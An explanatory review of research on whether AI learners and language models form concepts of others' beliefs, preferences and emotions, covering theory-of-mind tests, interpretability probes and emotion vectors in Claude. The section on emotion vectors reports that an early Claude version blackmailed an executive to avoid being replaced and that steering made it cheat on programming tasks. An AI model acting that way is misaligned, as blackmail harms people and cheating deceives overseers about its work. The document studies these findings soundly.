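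EMOTE does this in two steps. The learner already has a value function, trained by reward, that estimates how good each action is for itself. A second network, the Imagination Network, takes the scene facing the other player and alters it. The learner's value function then evaluates the altered scene. Training adjusts the Imagination Network to reduce

(1 − δ) × (error in predicting the other's action) + δ × (change to the scene),

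where δ is a number between 0 and 1 that the researchers choose. The network thus looks for a small change to the scene that would lead the learner to do what the other player did. It learns from observed actions without labels for the other's wants, but it relies on a value function that came from reward.

In games where each player collected pellets of its own colour, the Imagination Network tended to change the other player's pellets to the learner's colour. It often replaced the learner's pellets with bare floor, since the other player had no use for them. In two of the games, which player could harm the other depended on whether the learner had recently pressed a button. The network learned to reverse the button's status, because the other player fled when the learner would attack and attacked when the learner would flee.

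EMOTE doesn't assume that others want exactly what the learner wants, unlike the toddlers who offered crackers to someone who liked broccoli. It also offers a practical way to resolve the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann describe, because it considers only wants that resemble the learner's own after some translation. With this restriction, the learner can conclude, for example, that the other player likes its pellets rather than hates them. But EMOTE assumes this resemblance and can't check it from behaviour.

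The method is less reliable when the players' situations don't correspond. In one game, a door stood between the other player and one of its pellets, and only the learner could press the button that opened it. The Imagination Network sometimes represented the button as a pellet. The other player kept moving towards the door, and the button was just in front of it, so this interpretation fitted the player's movements but misidentified the object the player wanted.

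Senadeera and colleagues used what EMOTE inferred the other player wanted to make the learner more considerate. The learner harmed the other player less often than a selfish learner did, even though it earned points for doing so. It was more considerate because the designers gave it a separate rule that added EMOTE's estimate of the other player's reward to the learner's own.

### Units that respond to both players' distress

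In the studies so far, the designers built the learner to reuse its own machinery. *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment* (Wyrick, 2025), a master's dissertation, looked instead for reuse that arises in training. It claims to find both artificial units that resemble mirror neurons and a functional basis for empathy.

Wyrick created a game in which two characters, Frog and Toad, hop across a landscape and lose energy on rough ground. A character without energy is stuck until it catches a fly or the other character helps it. Small networks learned to choose Frog's best action by training on about six million game states that a program had labelled with that action. Training was supervised, and no network had to predict what Toad would do.

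To measure mirroring, Wyrick recorded how much each unit's average activity rose when only Frog was in distress and when only Toad was, then took the smaller of the two increases as the unit's score. In one network, a unit's average activity was 0.003 when neither was in distress, 0.054 when only Frog was and 0.039 when only Toad was, so its score was about 0.036. The index for the whole network is the average of all its units' scores.

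The way the game represents distress could produce this result without any concept of distress. The game marks a character's square with a number, normally 4 for a hopping Frog and 5 for a hopping Toad, but 9 for either character in distress. A unit that responds to 9s will therefore respond to both characters. When both were in distress, the same unit's activity rose to 0.129. Wyrick attributes this to the network's uncertainty about which character is which, but a unit that adds up 9s would also become more active, since there are two of them. Rough ground may contribute too, since characters run out of energy there.

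Unexpectedly, the index also peaked early in training, then declined as the networks got better at choosing the right action. Wyrick suggests that the networks need the most flexible representations at that early stage. The decline would equally make sense if the networks at first confuse the two characters and then learn to tell them apart, much as Byrnes expects a learner to stop reacting to Anna's coffee as if the coffee were its own.

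The connections are not strong evidence of empathy either. The unit that received the clearest signal from the supposed mirror units led mainly to "leap", which takes Frog away from rough ground. One route to "help" came from units that responded mostly to Toad's distress, and another combined these with some of the mirror units. Wyrick traced the routes by connection strength, but did not report switching off the mirror units to see whether Frog helped less. A better experiment would give the two characters' distress different codes, keep the terrain the same, and then change the shared units.

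### Simple worlds and simple preferences

ToMnet provides the most direct support for the emergence claim, because it learned about preferences without labels, rewards or a self-model. But its agents were easy to predict. If each agent's favourite is one of four objects, the observer needs only log₂(4) = 2 bits to record it, compared with about 525 bits for Anna's ranking of 100 foods. The agents' favourites never changed, and in the simplest experiments the agents always took the best route. A network that has the layout of the maze and stores those two bits can predict almost everything an agent will do.

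When agents have simple and stable preferences, learning to predict them can produce a variable for what they prefer. ToMnet applied this variable to new agents and new mazes, but always with the same four objects. It would need a richer concept to infer that someone who likes coffee in the kitchen will probably want it in a hotel, or that someone walking quickly past the café is late rather than indifferent to coffee.

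These experiments provide no comparable evidence about emotions. Distress in Frog and Toad is a number the game supplies as part of the scene. To test whether an emotion concept emerges, researchers could give agents a hidden state that follows various setbacks, lasts for several steps and changes many of their later actions. If a network trained only to predict these agents learned to store that state as one variable, it should need only a few examples of a new kind of setback to predict all the effects of that setback.

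## What language models' answers show about their grasp of other minds

A language model first learns only to predict text, much of it about people. To continue a story in which Anna finds the coffee tin empty, it has to predict what she does, what she says and how the narrator describes her mood. If learning by prediction is enough to produce the concept that other people have values and emotions, a large language model should have it.

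However, most of the models researchers have tested went through further training. Developers usually train them on examples of instructions with good answers and then on human ratings, and lately also reward them for solving problems with checkable answers. If a finished model correctly predicts Anna's frustration, any stage of training may be responsible. Researchers can therefore best test the emergence claim on base models, which have been trained only to predict text, and on checkpoints, the copies that developers save during training.

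### The early dispute

In 2023, Michal Kosinski reported that models such as GPT-3.5 passed classic false-belief tests, and suggested that theory of mind had emerged as a by-product of learning language. Tomer Ullman then found that small changes to the stories made the models fail. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of putting transparent doors on the cupboards in the story about Maxi's chocolate, so that Maxi can see where the chocolate has been moved. A model that still expects him to look in the old place may only have learned how such stories usually end.

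In the same year, Sean Trott and colleagues used GPT-3 to ask how much of the human ability exposure to language could explain. They wrote 12 new stories in 16 versions each. In one, David puts some wine in the garage and goes out, and Marta moves it to the fridge. The passage ends with "David thinks the wine is in the", and the researchers calculate

log₂ (P(garage) / P(fridge)).

A positive number means the model predicts that David will be wrong about where the wine is. That prediction is correct if he was away when Marta moved it, but not in the versions where he watched her. GPT-3 was right about three-quarters of the time, compared with 82.7% for the 613 people who each completed one passage.

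### Models that have only predicted text

In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with 41 models whose weights are public. Only 14 responded reliably to whether the character had seen the move. The average score was 56.4%, compared with 50% for guessing. The best models, including the base version of OLMo 2 13B (13 billion adjustable parameters), scored 74.5%. A tenfold increase in parameters went with a gain of about eight percentage points, while instruction training made no clear difference.

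No model fully accounted for the human answers. Knowing whether the character had seen the move always helped predict what people would answer, even after taking the model's probabilities into account. People may therefore rely on something besides the patterns these models learned from text.

*Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) uses the same passages and breaks down the results by wording. This table gives the percentage of correct answers for four sizes of OLMo 2 at the end of pretraining, the text-prediction stage.

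| What the character saw, and the wording | 1B | 7B | 13B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed the move, "goes to get" | 25.0% | 4.2% | 54.2% | 83.3% |
| Missed the move, "thinks" | 29.2% | 56.2% | 93.8% | 97.9% |
| Saw the move, "goes to get" | 77.1% | 100% | 89.6% | 75.0% |
| Saw the move, "thinks" | 75.0% | 68.8% | 18.8% | 35.4% |

The 13B model scored 93.8% when the character had a false belief but 18.8% when the character had watched the move, so the higher score isn't good evidence that it had mastered false belief. After "thinks", it usually chose the old location whatever the character had seen. The 7B model made the opposite mistake after "goes to get" and nearly always chose the real location.

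The average of the two "goes to get" rows is more informative, because a model that always chooses the same location would average 50%. The averages are 51%, 52%, 72% and 79% from the smallest model to the largest. The 32B model was trained only to predict text, and its 79% is close to the 82.7% people scored across all the wordings. This is good evidence that text prediction can make a model sensitive to what a character knows. The exact scores are less certain. The 13B model's four figures average 64%, about ten points below what Trott and colleagues found for its base version. The two teams calculated word probabilities differently and may have tested different checkpoints.

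The effect of "thinks" probably comes from how people use the word. Someone who knows that Bo went to the store would normally say "Alex knows that Bo went to the store", and "thinks" suggests that Alex may be wrong. Trott and colleagues found the same bias in people, with a strength near the middle of the models' range. So text prediction seems to explain this human bias better than it explains people's sensitivity to what a character has seen.

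### When the ability appears

OLMo 2 learned grammar long before it learned to track beliefs. Kouwenhoven and colleagues found that it passed 80% on a grammar test well within the first 1% of its training data, but did better than chance on false-belief tests only after 12.5%. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (Rivière, Jones and Trott, 2026) compared its checkpoints with those of Pythia, an older family trained on roughly a tenth as much text. Pythia models of every size stayed at chance, and so did the smallest OLMo 2 model, despite being trained on more text. A model therefore needed both enough capacity and enough data, as we would expect if a variable for belief becomes worth adding only after many examples.

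The OLMo 2 13B model also learned to predict where the objects were before it learned to predict where a mistaken character would look. This order makes sense if tracking beliefs depends on tracking facts. But other questions showed that the model tracked the story poorly. When the passage ended with "Marta thinks the wine is in the", the model favoured the garage, although Marta had moved the wine to the fridge herself. It favoured the garage even more when David was absent, though the question was about Marta. It also tended to name Marta when asked who had originally put the wine in the garage.

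The model had learned that someone's absence matters, but it often lost track of whose belief the absence affects. This is a serious gap in a concept of other minds, because a belief or preference helps predict behaviour only if the learner attributes it to the right person. The model had also read orders of magnitude more language than a person encounters in a lifetime.

Later training can greatly change a model's answers without necessarily adding the underlying ability. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) tested models on questions about what one character believes about another's false belief. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B scored 9% and the instruction-trained version 94%. Base models failed at every size up to 32B when they had to complete the text without help. But the 7B and 14B base models could reach the maximum score when the prompt included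 an explicit scaffold, so they already had much of the ability before instruction training.

### Leaked tests and shortcuts

The classic tests are widely available online, often with the answers, so a model may have memorised them. Kouwenhoven and colleagues searched the training data of OLMo 2 and found none of the 192 passages. The model therefore probably did not memorise the answers, but it could still have learned the general pattern from similar stories. To rule that out, researchers would have to train a model on text without any such stories.

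The design of the passages rules out some simpler shortcuts. Each location is mentioned twice, and the first and last locations mentioned vary between passages, so always choosing the last one doesn't help a model. In some versions David sees the move, and a model that always answers as if the character were mistaken gets those versions wrong.

Another approach is to write new tests. Van Duijn and colleagues describe ToMBench, which has 2,860 new questions covering 31 social abilities, and ExploreToM, a program that searches for difficult stories. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B, both from 2024, scored only slightly above chance on ExploreToM's stories. Training on them raised accuracy by about 27 points, but the trained models may have learned the program's style as well as how to track beliefs.

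*Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) tested GPT-5, DeepSeek R1, Grok 3 mini and Claude on 14 new stories based on Ullman's alterations, since newer models might have seen the originals. It tested Claude both with and without the reasoning text it can write before answering. All the models got a perfect score on the standard first-order false-belief test. On the altered stories, Claude averaged 71% with reasoning and 50% without.

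In one story, Jake puts toys in a shoe box and labels it "nike shoes" himself. Without reasoning, Claude answered that Jake believes the box contains shoes. When the researchers asked why, it corrected itself and pointed out that Jake had just packed the toys. De Haan and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps a model reach a solution it can already find, rather than giving it a new kind of theory of mind.

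All the models failed both stories of one kind. In one of them, Adu puts a flower on a chest and leaves, and Lin moves it to a suitcase in the same room. The flower seems to be in plain view, so Adu should see it when he comes in. But in its reasoning, Claude classified the story as "a classic false belief task" and concluded that Adu would look on the chest. De Haan and colleagues suggest that the models fail because they can't picture the scene. A learned shortcut seems at least as likely, since Claude matched the story to a well-known test. These models are from 2025 or earlier, so later ones may do better.

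### Inferring what someone wants

Tests of belief give little evidence about whether a model understands that people want different things. To show that it does, a model has to infer preferences from choices. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) uses an agent that walks towards one of several restaurants. The researchers vary which restaurants are open and which way the agent goes, and compare the models with an ideal observer that uses Bayes' rule.

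The closed restaurants make this a good test, much like Luo and Baillargeon's experiment with infants, because a model that has only learned to associate going somewhere with liking it will draw the same conclusion whether or not the other restaurants are open.

In the paper's own method, the language model proposes what the agent might prefer and which actions would follow, and inverse planning then weighs the possibilities. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a related method, thought-tracing, in which a model keeps several hypotheses about someone's mental state and reweighs them after each action. Models using this method did better on several tests than reasoning models such as o1 and DeepSeek R1, and produced shorter outputs. Language models may therefore have learned a good deal about what people with particular wants would do, but have trouble combining it over a series of actions.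 Since the designers supplied the procedure, this success is weaker evidence for the emergence claim than a base model's unaided answer would be.

Language models still have difficulty inferring preferences from observed behaviour. In *Inferring the Unspoken* (2025), models watched demonstrations and had to name the user's underlying preference, such as going to the sink before using a knife. Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly named about 63% of preferences about options and 52% about sequences. In some scenes, no model identified the preference. The vision-based models also succeeded on largely different examples in the two settings, which the researchers take as a sign that these models relied on details of the scene rather than a general rule.

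Even so, putting a preference into words helped. A system that had first stated that the user goes to the sink before using the knife was much more likely to include the sink in its plan. That statement leaves out the details of the demonstration and keeps what would also apply in another kitchen, as a concept of Anna's preference should.

Text may also teach models which explanations of a choice are plausible. Any two options differ in many ways, and most differences don't matter to the person choosing. *From Weights to Words* (2026) reports that language models reliably give reasonable explanations when asked why someone made a choice, and credits this to pretraining. This fits Armstrong and Mindermann's view that people share assumptions about what others want. But a reasonable explanation may still be wrong, as with Anna's late tax return.

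### Preferences that differ from the common one

None of these experiments isolates the ability that the broccoli test is meant to measure, which is attributing an unusual preference to someone and keeping it separate from what most people like. A high average score would not show that a model has this ability. Suppose that 80% of the characters in a test prefer crackers to broccoli, and that everyone picks their favourite 90% of the time. A model that always predicts crackers will be right 74% of the time without representing anyone's individual taste.

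A better test would measure how the prediction changes as evidence accumulates. An ideal observer gives a new character a 26% chance of choosing broccoli. After seeing her choose it once, the observer raises the probability that she prefers broccoli to

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 69%,

and the chance that she chooses it next time to 65%. After a second broccoli choice, that chance is 86%. If a different character then sits down at the table, it should go back to 26% for him. A model that keeps predicting crackers for her relies too much on the common preference, while one that now predicts broccoli for him has failed to link the preference to one person. Researchers could run this test on a base model by comparing the probabilities of "crackers" and "broccoli", as they do for "garage" and "fridge".

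Existing tests come closer when they ask what a particular character wants. In ToMATO, which van Duijn and colleagues describe, language models play characters who know different things. The models write down their character's thoughts before each line of dialogue, and these thoughts supply the answers to questions about beliefs, intentions, desires, emotions and knowledge. Even strong models did worse than people, particularly on false beliefs. But because language models wrote the thoughts, the test may miss ways in which real people are less predictable.

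### Predicting emotions from events

Many tests of emotion use appraisal theory, which holds that what people feel depends on how they evaluate an event. When Anna finds the coffee tin empty, she may be angry with her flatmate if she thinks he finished it, or annoyed with herself if she thinks she forgot to buy more. *Modeling Subjectivity in Cognitive Appraisal with Language Models* (2025) lists other appraisals besides responsibility, including how sudden the event was, whether the person could have predicted it and whether it mattered to their goals. A model that judges these correctly is doing more than associating an event with an emotion word.

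*Too Categorical to be Human* (2025) cites earlier studies in which language models predicted appraisals nearly as well as human annotators did. *GPT-4 Emulates Average-Human Emotional Cognition from a Third-Person Perspective* (2024) tested the next step, from appraisals to emotions. It used regression to measure how much each appraisal contributes to an emotion rating, and found largely similar patterns in GPT-4 and people. Among the differences, GPT-4 linked disgust with unexpected events, while people linked it with long-term consequences. The researchers considered such differences negligible compared with the similarities.

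That comparison is with the average person's judgment of someone else. The average judgment is unreliable for anyone whose reaction is unusual, and readers can be wrong about what a writer felt. Houlihan and colleagues' game-show study had the same limitation.

*CAREBench* (2026) went further by using the answers of the people who had lived through the events. For 100 stories about these events, two evaluators compared the writer's account with explanations from six models and one human reader. The models' explanations were more consistent with the writer's than the human reader's were on all five appraisals. But when the evaluators picked the single best response, the human reader did better on two of the appraisals, how much control the writer had and how certain the situation was.

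The models therefore did well against a human baseline, and on what the writers themselves reported. One of their largest advantages was on congruence, or whether an event helped or hindered what the person wanted. Congruence is the appraisal most closely connected with values, but the evaluators agreed least about it, so the advantage is uncertain.

Predicting what someone does because of an emotion may be harder. *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of GPT-4 in Annotating Emotion Appraisal Ratings* (2025) cites a 2023 study by Tak and Gratch in which GPT models matched people's appraisals well but struggled to predict how strong an emotion would be and how the person would cope with it. Coping is the link between Anna's frustration and what she does next. Those models are old, so the weakness may have shrunk since.

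A model can also work out the right emotion and then give the wrong answer. In another of de Haan and colleagues' stories, a friend has told Jake that a box labelled as shoes contains toys, and Jake believes him. DeepSeek R1 had to judge whether Jake, who loves shoes, is delighted when he reads the label. It reasoned that he shouldn't be, because he knows there are no shoes inside. It then treated the statement it had to judge as part of the story and answered that he was delighted.

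These results support the emergence claim less directly than the false-belief results for OLMo 2 do. GPT-4, for example, had received instruction training and human feedback before anyone tested it on emotions. To find out what prediction contributed, researchers would need to give the same stories to base models and their checkpoints. Even then, label-like words in the training text would remain a problem.

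### Predicting others and acting on the prediction

Models don't always act on what they can predict about others. In a game that van Duijn and colleagues describe, two players each prefer a different option, but both do better if they choose the same one. People typically alternate between the two options. Elif Akata and colleagues found that GPT-4 could predict a partner's alternating choices when asked, but kept choosing its own preferred option. It coordinated much better when prompted to predict the partner's move before choosing its own.

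GPT-4 therefore had the information, but didn't use it to make its choices until it had written the prediction down. Text prediction gives a model practice at forecasting what people do next, which is different from choosing a good response to them. Similarly, learning to predict a partner's actions didn't help Raileanu and colleagues' small agents collect the partner's coins. A failure to coordinate is thus weak evidence that a model lacks a concept of the other player's goals.

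More reasoning doesn't reliably close the gap. In Decrypto, a word-guessing game, reasoning models did worse than older models without reasoning, and language models did worse than both people and a simple program that compares word meanings. Gong and colleagues (2026) found that accuracy on three theory-of-mind tests tended to fall as the reasoning became longer. Claude's improvement on the altered stories shows that reasoning can help with a short problem. But in a longer exchange, a model also has to update its view of the other player and act on it at every turn.

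## Representations of belief and emotion inside language models

A language model can contain information that its answers don't reveal, as when GPT-4 could predict its partner's moves but didn't act on the prediction. It can also reach the right answer through a shortcut. Researchers therefore measure a model's internal activity while it reads, and then change that activity to see whether the answer changes.

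A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each token has a vector, a long list of numbers. Each layer updates these vectors, partly through attention, which copies information from earlier tokens. The model then predicts the next token from the last token's vector.

### What probes and steering can show

Suppose a tiny model reads a story about Anna, and its last vector contains just two numbers, a and b. Both are 1 if the story makes her frustrated and −1 if it makes her content. The model calculates the probability that she slams the door from b alone:

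P(slams the door) = 1 / (1 + e^(−3b))

This gives 95% when she is frustrated and 5% when she is content.

Suppose a language model stores the same information about a story in two numbers, a and b. A probe that reads only a will classify every story correctly. But if researchers change a from 1 to −1, the model's prediction stays at 95%, because nothing later in the model uses a. If they change b instead, the prediction falls to 5%. Researchers can therefore use a probe to find out whether the information is present, but they need to change the numbers, which is called steering, to find out which copy affects the prediction.

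In a real model, the vectors have thousands of numbers, and researchers steer the model by adding a multiple of a chosen direction to them. A related method, patching, copies activity from one text into the model while it processes another. Both methods can mislead. A large enough change in almost any direction will disturb the output, so experiments need to compare the chosen direction with random ones. A change that has no effect may have been too small, or other activity may have outweighed it.

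### A character's belief and the reader's

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) made an early attempt to find beliefs inside a model, Mistral-7B-Instruct. In one of their stories, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version but not in the other. Each story ended with a statement about what the pitcher contains. They then used probes to classify the statement as true or false, both from Noor's point of view and from that of a reader who knows everything.

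The researchers trained separate probes on each of the model's attention heads, the components that copy information between tokens. Probes on many heads could identify what the reader knows. Probes on most heads could not identify what the character believes, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers identified it with over 80% accuracy.

Steering gave a more complicated result. This table shows how often two models correctly answered questions about a character's belief. The last column counts a story only if the model got both versions right.

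| Model and steering | Character saw the change | Character missed it | Both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, no steering | 95% | 33% | 31% |
| Mistral, towards the character's belief | 96% | 30% | 29% |
| Mistral, away from the reader's belief | 84% | 49% | 41% |
| Mistral, towards "true for the character, false for the reader" | 85% | 66% | 58% |
| DeepSeek, no steering | 73% | 47% | 37% |
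| DeepSeek, towards "true for the character, false for the reader" | 63% | 74% | 38% |

Steering Mistral along the direction for the character's belief had almost no effect, although the probe could decode that belief. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a stronger signal for the reader's knowledge may have overpowered it. Steering along the direction that separates the character's point of view from the reader's had a large effect and also helped Mistral predict what a mistaken character would do.

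DeepSeek's results are less convincing. It got 63% of one version and 74% of the other right, so it must have got both right for at least 63 + 74 − 100 = 37% of the stories. The actual figure was 38%, almost the minimum. Steering seems mainly to have made it answer as if the character were mistaken, whether or not that was true. Mistral's improvement from 31% to 58% is better evidence, because a preference for one answer would not produce it.

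According to van Duijn and colleagues, Matteo Bortoletto and colleagues (2024) later tested several families of models and found that larger models and those trained to follow instructions represented beliefs more reliably. When the researchers reworded the prompt, the models' representations of the facts, as an all-knowing observer would see them, stayed fairly stable, but their representations of other people's beliefs changed even when the rewording should not have mattered. Small changes to a story can also disrupt the models' answers.

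### How a model looks up a belief

A probe can find a belief without showing how the model computed it. *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces the steps, mainly in Llama-3-70B-Instruct. In a story like those in the paper, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. The model is asked what Carla believes is in the cup.

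1. In layers 20 to 34, the model labels the characters, objects and drinks by their order in the story. Bob, the bottle and the beer each get a label meaning "first", and Carla, the cup and the coffee each get one meaning "second".
2. In layers 33 to 38, the word "coffee" holds copies of the labels for Carla and the cup, next to its own label as the second drink. This links the person, the object and the drink.
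3. The question mentions Carla and the cup, so the model also copies their labels to the end of the question. There, attention matches them with the copies at "coffee" and retrieves the label "second drink".
4. Between layers 52 and 56, the model uses "second drink" to find the drink with that label, and retrieves the word "coffee".

Prakash and colleagues call steps 3 and 4 lookbacks. In each, the model has put the same label in two places and uses the match to find information it stored earlier. They suggest this is useful because the story comes before the question, so the model can store each fact under a label and fetch it if the question requires it.

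The best evidence comes from patching. The researchers wrote a second story with different drinks and with the characters and objects in the opposite order, so that the correct answer was its first drink, tea. They then copied the vector at the end of the question from this story into the original. When they copied it after layer 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 cases. When they copied it between layers 34 and 52, the model consistently answered "beer", which is the first drink in the original but the wrong answer to both stories. At those layers, the copied vector must therefore have contained something like "first drink" and not yet the word "tea".

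If the story states that Carla can see what Bob does, she should also know what is in his bottle. The model then uses a third lookback. It gives a separate label to the sentence about who can see whom, and later tokens use that label to fetch information about the person observed. Between layers 24 and 31, patching either the sentence or the later tokens alone didn't change the answer, but patching both did, as expected if two copies of a label have to match. The researchers think the fetched information identifies the observed person, but they can't confirm this from stories with only two characters.

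These results show that the model can follow a systematic procedure instead of just recalling how such stories usually end. But the procedure seems mostly general, since labels that link Carla, a cup and coffee could equally well link a city, a museum and a painting. Only the lookback for who can see whom is specific to what people know, and even that could track what Carla has seen without a richer concept of belief. The models had also received instruction training, and the analysis covered only stories that they answered correctly.

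### One store for belief and reality

*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* reports similar experiments on base models, which bear more directly on the emergence claim. A typical text says that Anna believes a cup is blue, but the cup is really red. The model then completes a sentence about what Anna thinks or about the cup's actual color.

The study found a small group of directions in the model's activity that encodes the colour the model is about to give as its answer. Copying the activity along these directions from one text into another changes the answer to the first text's colour. Directions found with questions about Anna's belief also worked on questions about reality, with 89–95% of their full effect. The activity along these directions specifies a colour but not whether it is a belief or a fact.

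At the question, a separate group of directions selects which colour the model retrieves. If researchers copy the activity along these directions from a question about reality into one about Anna's belief, the model answers "red", the real colour in the belief question's text, not the colour from the other text. The directions that select belief and those that select reality are nearly at right angles to each other.

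The models use the same internal representation whether the text states what Anna believes or they have to infer it from what she saw. In the base models, directions found with one of these kinds of belief had 74–97% of their full effect on the other. So these models use a common format for the content of beliefs and facts, and separately select whose view is needed, much like a shared concept with a marker. But the texts were short and artificial, and the base models needed a few worked examples before they answered the questions about reality properly.

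This is weaker evidence for reuse than it may seem. Zhu and colleagues treat the all-knowing reader's view as the model's own belief. If that is right, the model represents Anna's belief in the same format as its own. But that view contains only facts about the story, not about the model.

All of these experiments asked the model explicit questions. Van Duijn and colleagues think the decisive test would be to change a model's representation of a belief while the model plays a cooperative card game such as Hanabi, in which players have to act on what others know without being asked about it. They know of no study that has done this.

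### Emotion vectors in Claude

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) give a fuller account of emotion representations in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model developed by their employer, Anthropic. They listed 171 words for emotions, such as "happy" and "desperate", and had the model write stories in which a character experiences each one. The model wrote 1,200 stories per emotion, 12 on each of 100 topics, for a total of 205,200.

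They then fed the stories back into the model and recorded its activity from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. For each emotion, they averaged the activity over its stories and subtracted the average across all emotions. They also removed the main patterns of activity that appear in emotionally neutral text. This left one direction per emotion, which they call an emotion vector.

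Because Claude wrote the stories, the vectors reflect what it associates with each emotion word, which might differ from what people feel. The researchers checked that the vectors also respond to matching passages in ordinary documents and to messages that imply an emotion without naming it. In one test, a user reports taking a dose of the painkiller Tylenol. As the dose rises to a dangerous level, the "afraid" vector becomes more active and the "calm" vector less active, although only a number in the message has changed. To respond this way, the model has to connect an event with its likely consequences and those consequences with fear, which a detector of emotional words could not do.

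The vectors are arranged much as psychologists arrange human emotions. They differ most along a direction that runs from fear and panic to joy and optimism. For the 45 emotions that also appear in a study of people, an emotion's position along this direction has a correlation of 0.81 with how pleasant people rate it. Position along the next direction has a correlation of 0.66 with how intense people rate the emotion (arousal). Sofroniew and colleagues don't find this surprising, and expect that even a simple model of word meanings might show a similar pattern. The match with human ratings is a useful check, but it doesn't show that the model knows what causes an emotion or what people do because of it.

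### From emotions to choices

To find out whether the vectors influence the model's choices, the researchers asked the model which activity it would prefer in every possible pair from a list of 64, presenting each pair in both orders. They converted the answers into Elo scores, which are used in chess to rank players by their results against one another. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2465, formatting data into tables scored 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583.

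The more an activity activated the "blissful" vector, the more the model tended to prefer it (a correlation of 0.71). For the "hostile" vector, the correlation was −0.74. The researchers then steered the model with one vector at a time while it read half of the activities. The "blissful" vector raised the Elo scores of those activities by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, if the model had chosen an activity half the time, it would now choose it 77% of the time with "blissful" steering and 15% with "hostile" steering. Across 35 vectors, the size of the steering effect closely followed the vector's original correlation with preference (a correlation of 0.85).

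Emotion vectors can also affect what the model does. In one test, Claude plays an email assistant that learns it is about to be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. An early version of the model blackmailed the executive in 22% of cases. Steering with the "desperate" vector raised this rate, and steering with the "calm" vector lowered it. The released version rarely behaves this way.

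Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that the "desperate" vector first became active on the executive's emails, in which he begs a colleague to keep his secret. It became active again when the assistant noted that it had only minutes left and decided on blackmail. The same vector therefore represented another character's desperation and influenced the assistant's own behaviour, as we would expect from the reuse claim.

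Steering with the "desperate" vector made the model cheat more often on programming tasks that it couldn't solve honestly, sometimes without any emotional language in its reasoning. The vector therefore affects behaviour as well as tone, as we would expect of an emotion concept.

### The speaker's emotion and the other person's

If Anna is frustrated and her flatmate is cheerful, a model that predicts their conversation has to keep the two emotions apart. Sofroniew and colleagues studied this with dialogues between a human and an AI assistant, choosing each party's emotion at random. For each emotion, they compared the model's activity during the turns of the party assigned that emotion with its activity during the other party's turns.

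The vector for the human's frustration during the human's turns was similar to the vector for the assistant's frustration during the assistant's turns. The vectors for each one's frustration while the other was speaking were also similar. But the vectors for the current speaker's emotions were nearly at right angles to those for the other speaker's emotions, though the relations among emotions were similar in both sets.

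A small example shows how both can be true. Suppose the model's vectors have four numbers, and it represents three emotions like this:

| Emotion | Present speaker feels it | Other speaker feels it |
|---|---|---|
| Frustrated | (−0.8, 0.6, 0, 0) | (0, 0, −0.8, 0.6) |
| Angry | (−0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) | (0, 0, −0.6, 0.8) |
| Sad | (−0.8, −0.6, 0, 0) | (0, 0, −0.8, −0.6) |

Researchers usually compare vectors by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. These vectors all have length 1, so we can calculate it by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. For the present speaker, frustration and anger have a similarity of 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, frustration and sadness have a similarity of 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28, and anger and sadness have a similarity of 0. The results are the same for the other speaker. But the similarity between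 the present speaker's frustration and the other speaker's frustration is 0, because wherever one vector has a nonzero number, the other has a zero.

This doesn't fit full sharing, in which the model would have one vector for frustration and a separate marker for who feels it. The two frustration vectors would then point the same way apart from the marker, and a probe trained on the present speaker's frustration would also detect the other speaker's, whereas in the example it would detect nothing.

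The model uses two sets of emotion vectors, one for whoever is speaking and one for the other participant, rather than a separate set for each character or for the assistant. Anna's frustration is in the first set while she speaks and in the second while her flatmate replies. The assistant's emotions use the same two sets as the user's. The researchers found the same pattern when they replaced the human and the assistant with characters who had generic names. For 20 characters and 171 emotions, this arrangement takes 342 vectors, compared with 3,420 if each character had its own set and 171 if all characters shared one.

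So the model avoids most of the duplication that Beren Millidge considers wasteful, but it keeps two versions of each emotion. Keeping both may help it predict text. A frustrated speaker's next words are likely to sound frustrated, but when the other person is frustrated, the next words depend on how the speaker responds, perhaps with an apology or a joke. In line with this, Sofroniew and colleagues found signs that the vectors for the other speaker's emotion also contain information about how the present speaker might react.

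The similar relations in the two sets don't prove that the model built one set from the other. Anger resembles frustration more than sadness whoever feels it, so a model that learned the two sets separately could learn the same pattern in each. The right angles are also weaker evidence of separation than they seem, because two unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always nearly at right angles. A test like Heyes's goggles test would be more informative. Researchers could teach a model an invented emotion only through speakers who describe their own feelings, then test whether it can predict how someone else will respond to a person with that emotion.

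The vectors for the present speaker apply to whoever is speaking, so they aren't a self-model either. The vectors from the original stories, which are about characters in the third person, are more similar to the present speaker's vectors than to the other speaker's. Claude therefore seems to use the same emotion concepts when it writes as the assistant as it does for characters in general. This supports the idea that a language model learns about emotions from many people and later applies what it has learned to its own role.

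### The search for a lasting emotion

The emotion vectors mostly represent whichever emotion is relevant to the current words or the next ones. They don't track the anger a person can keep feeling through a conversation about the weather. When a text describes one calm person and one upset person, the "calm" vector becomes active again when the text returns to the calm person. The model seems to link the emotion to the person and retrieve it later, much as it looks up a belief.

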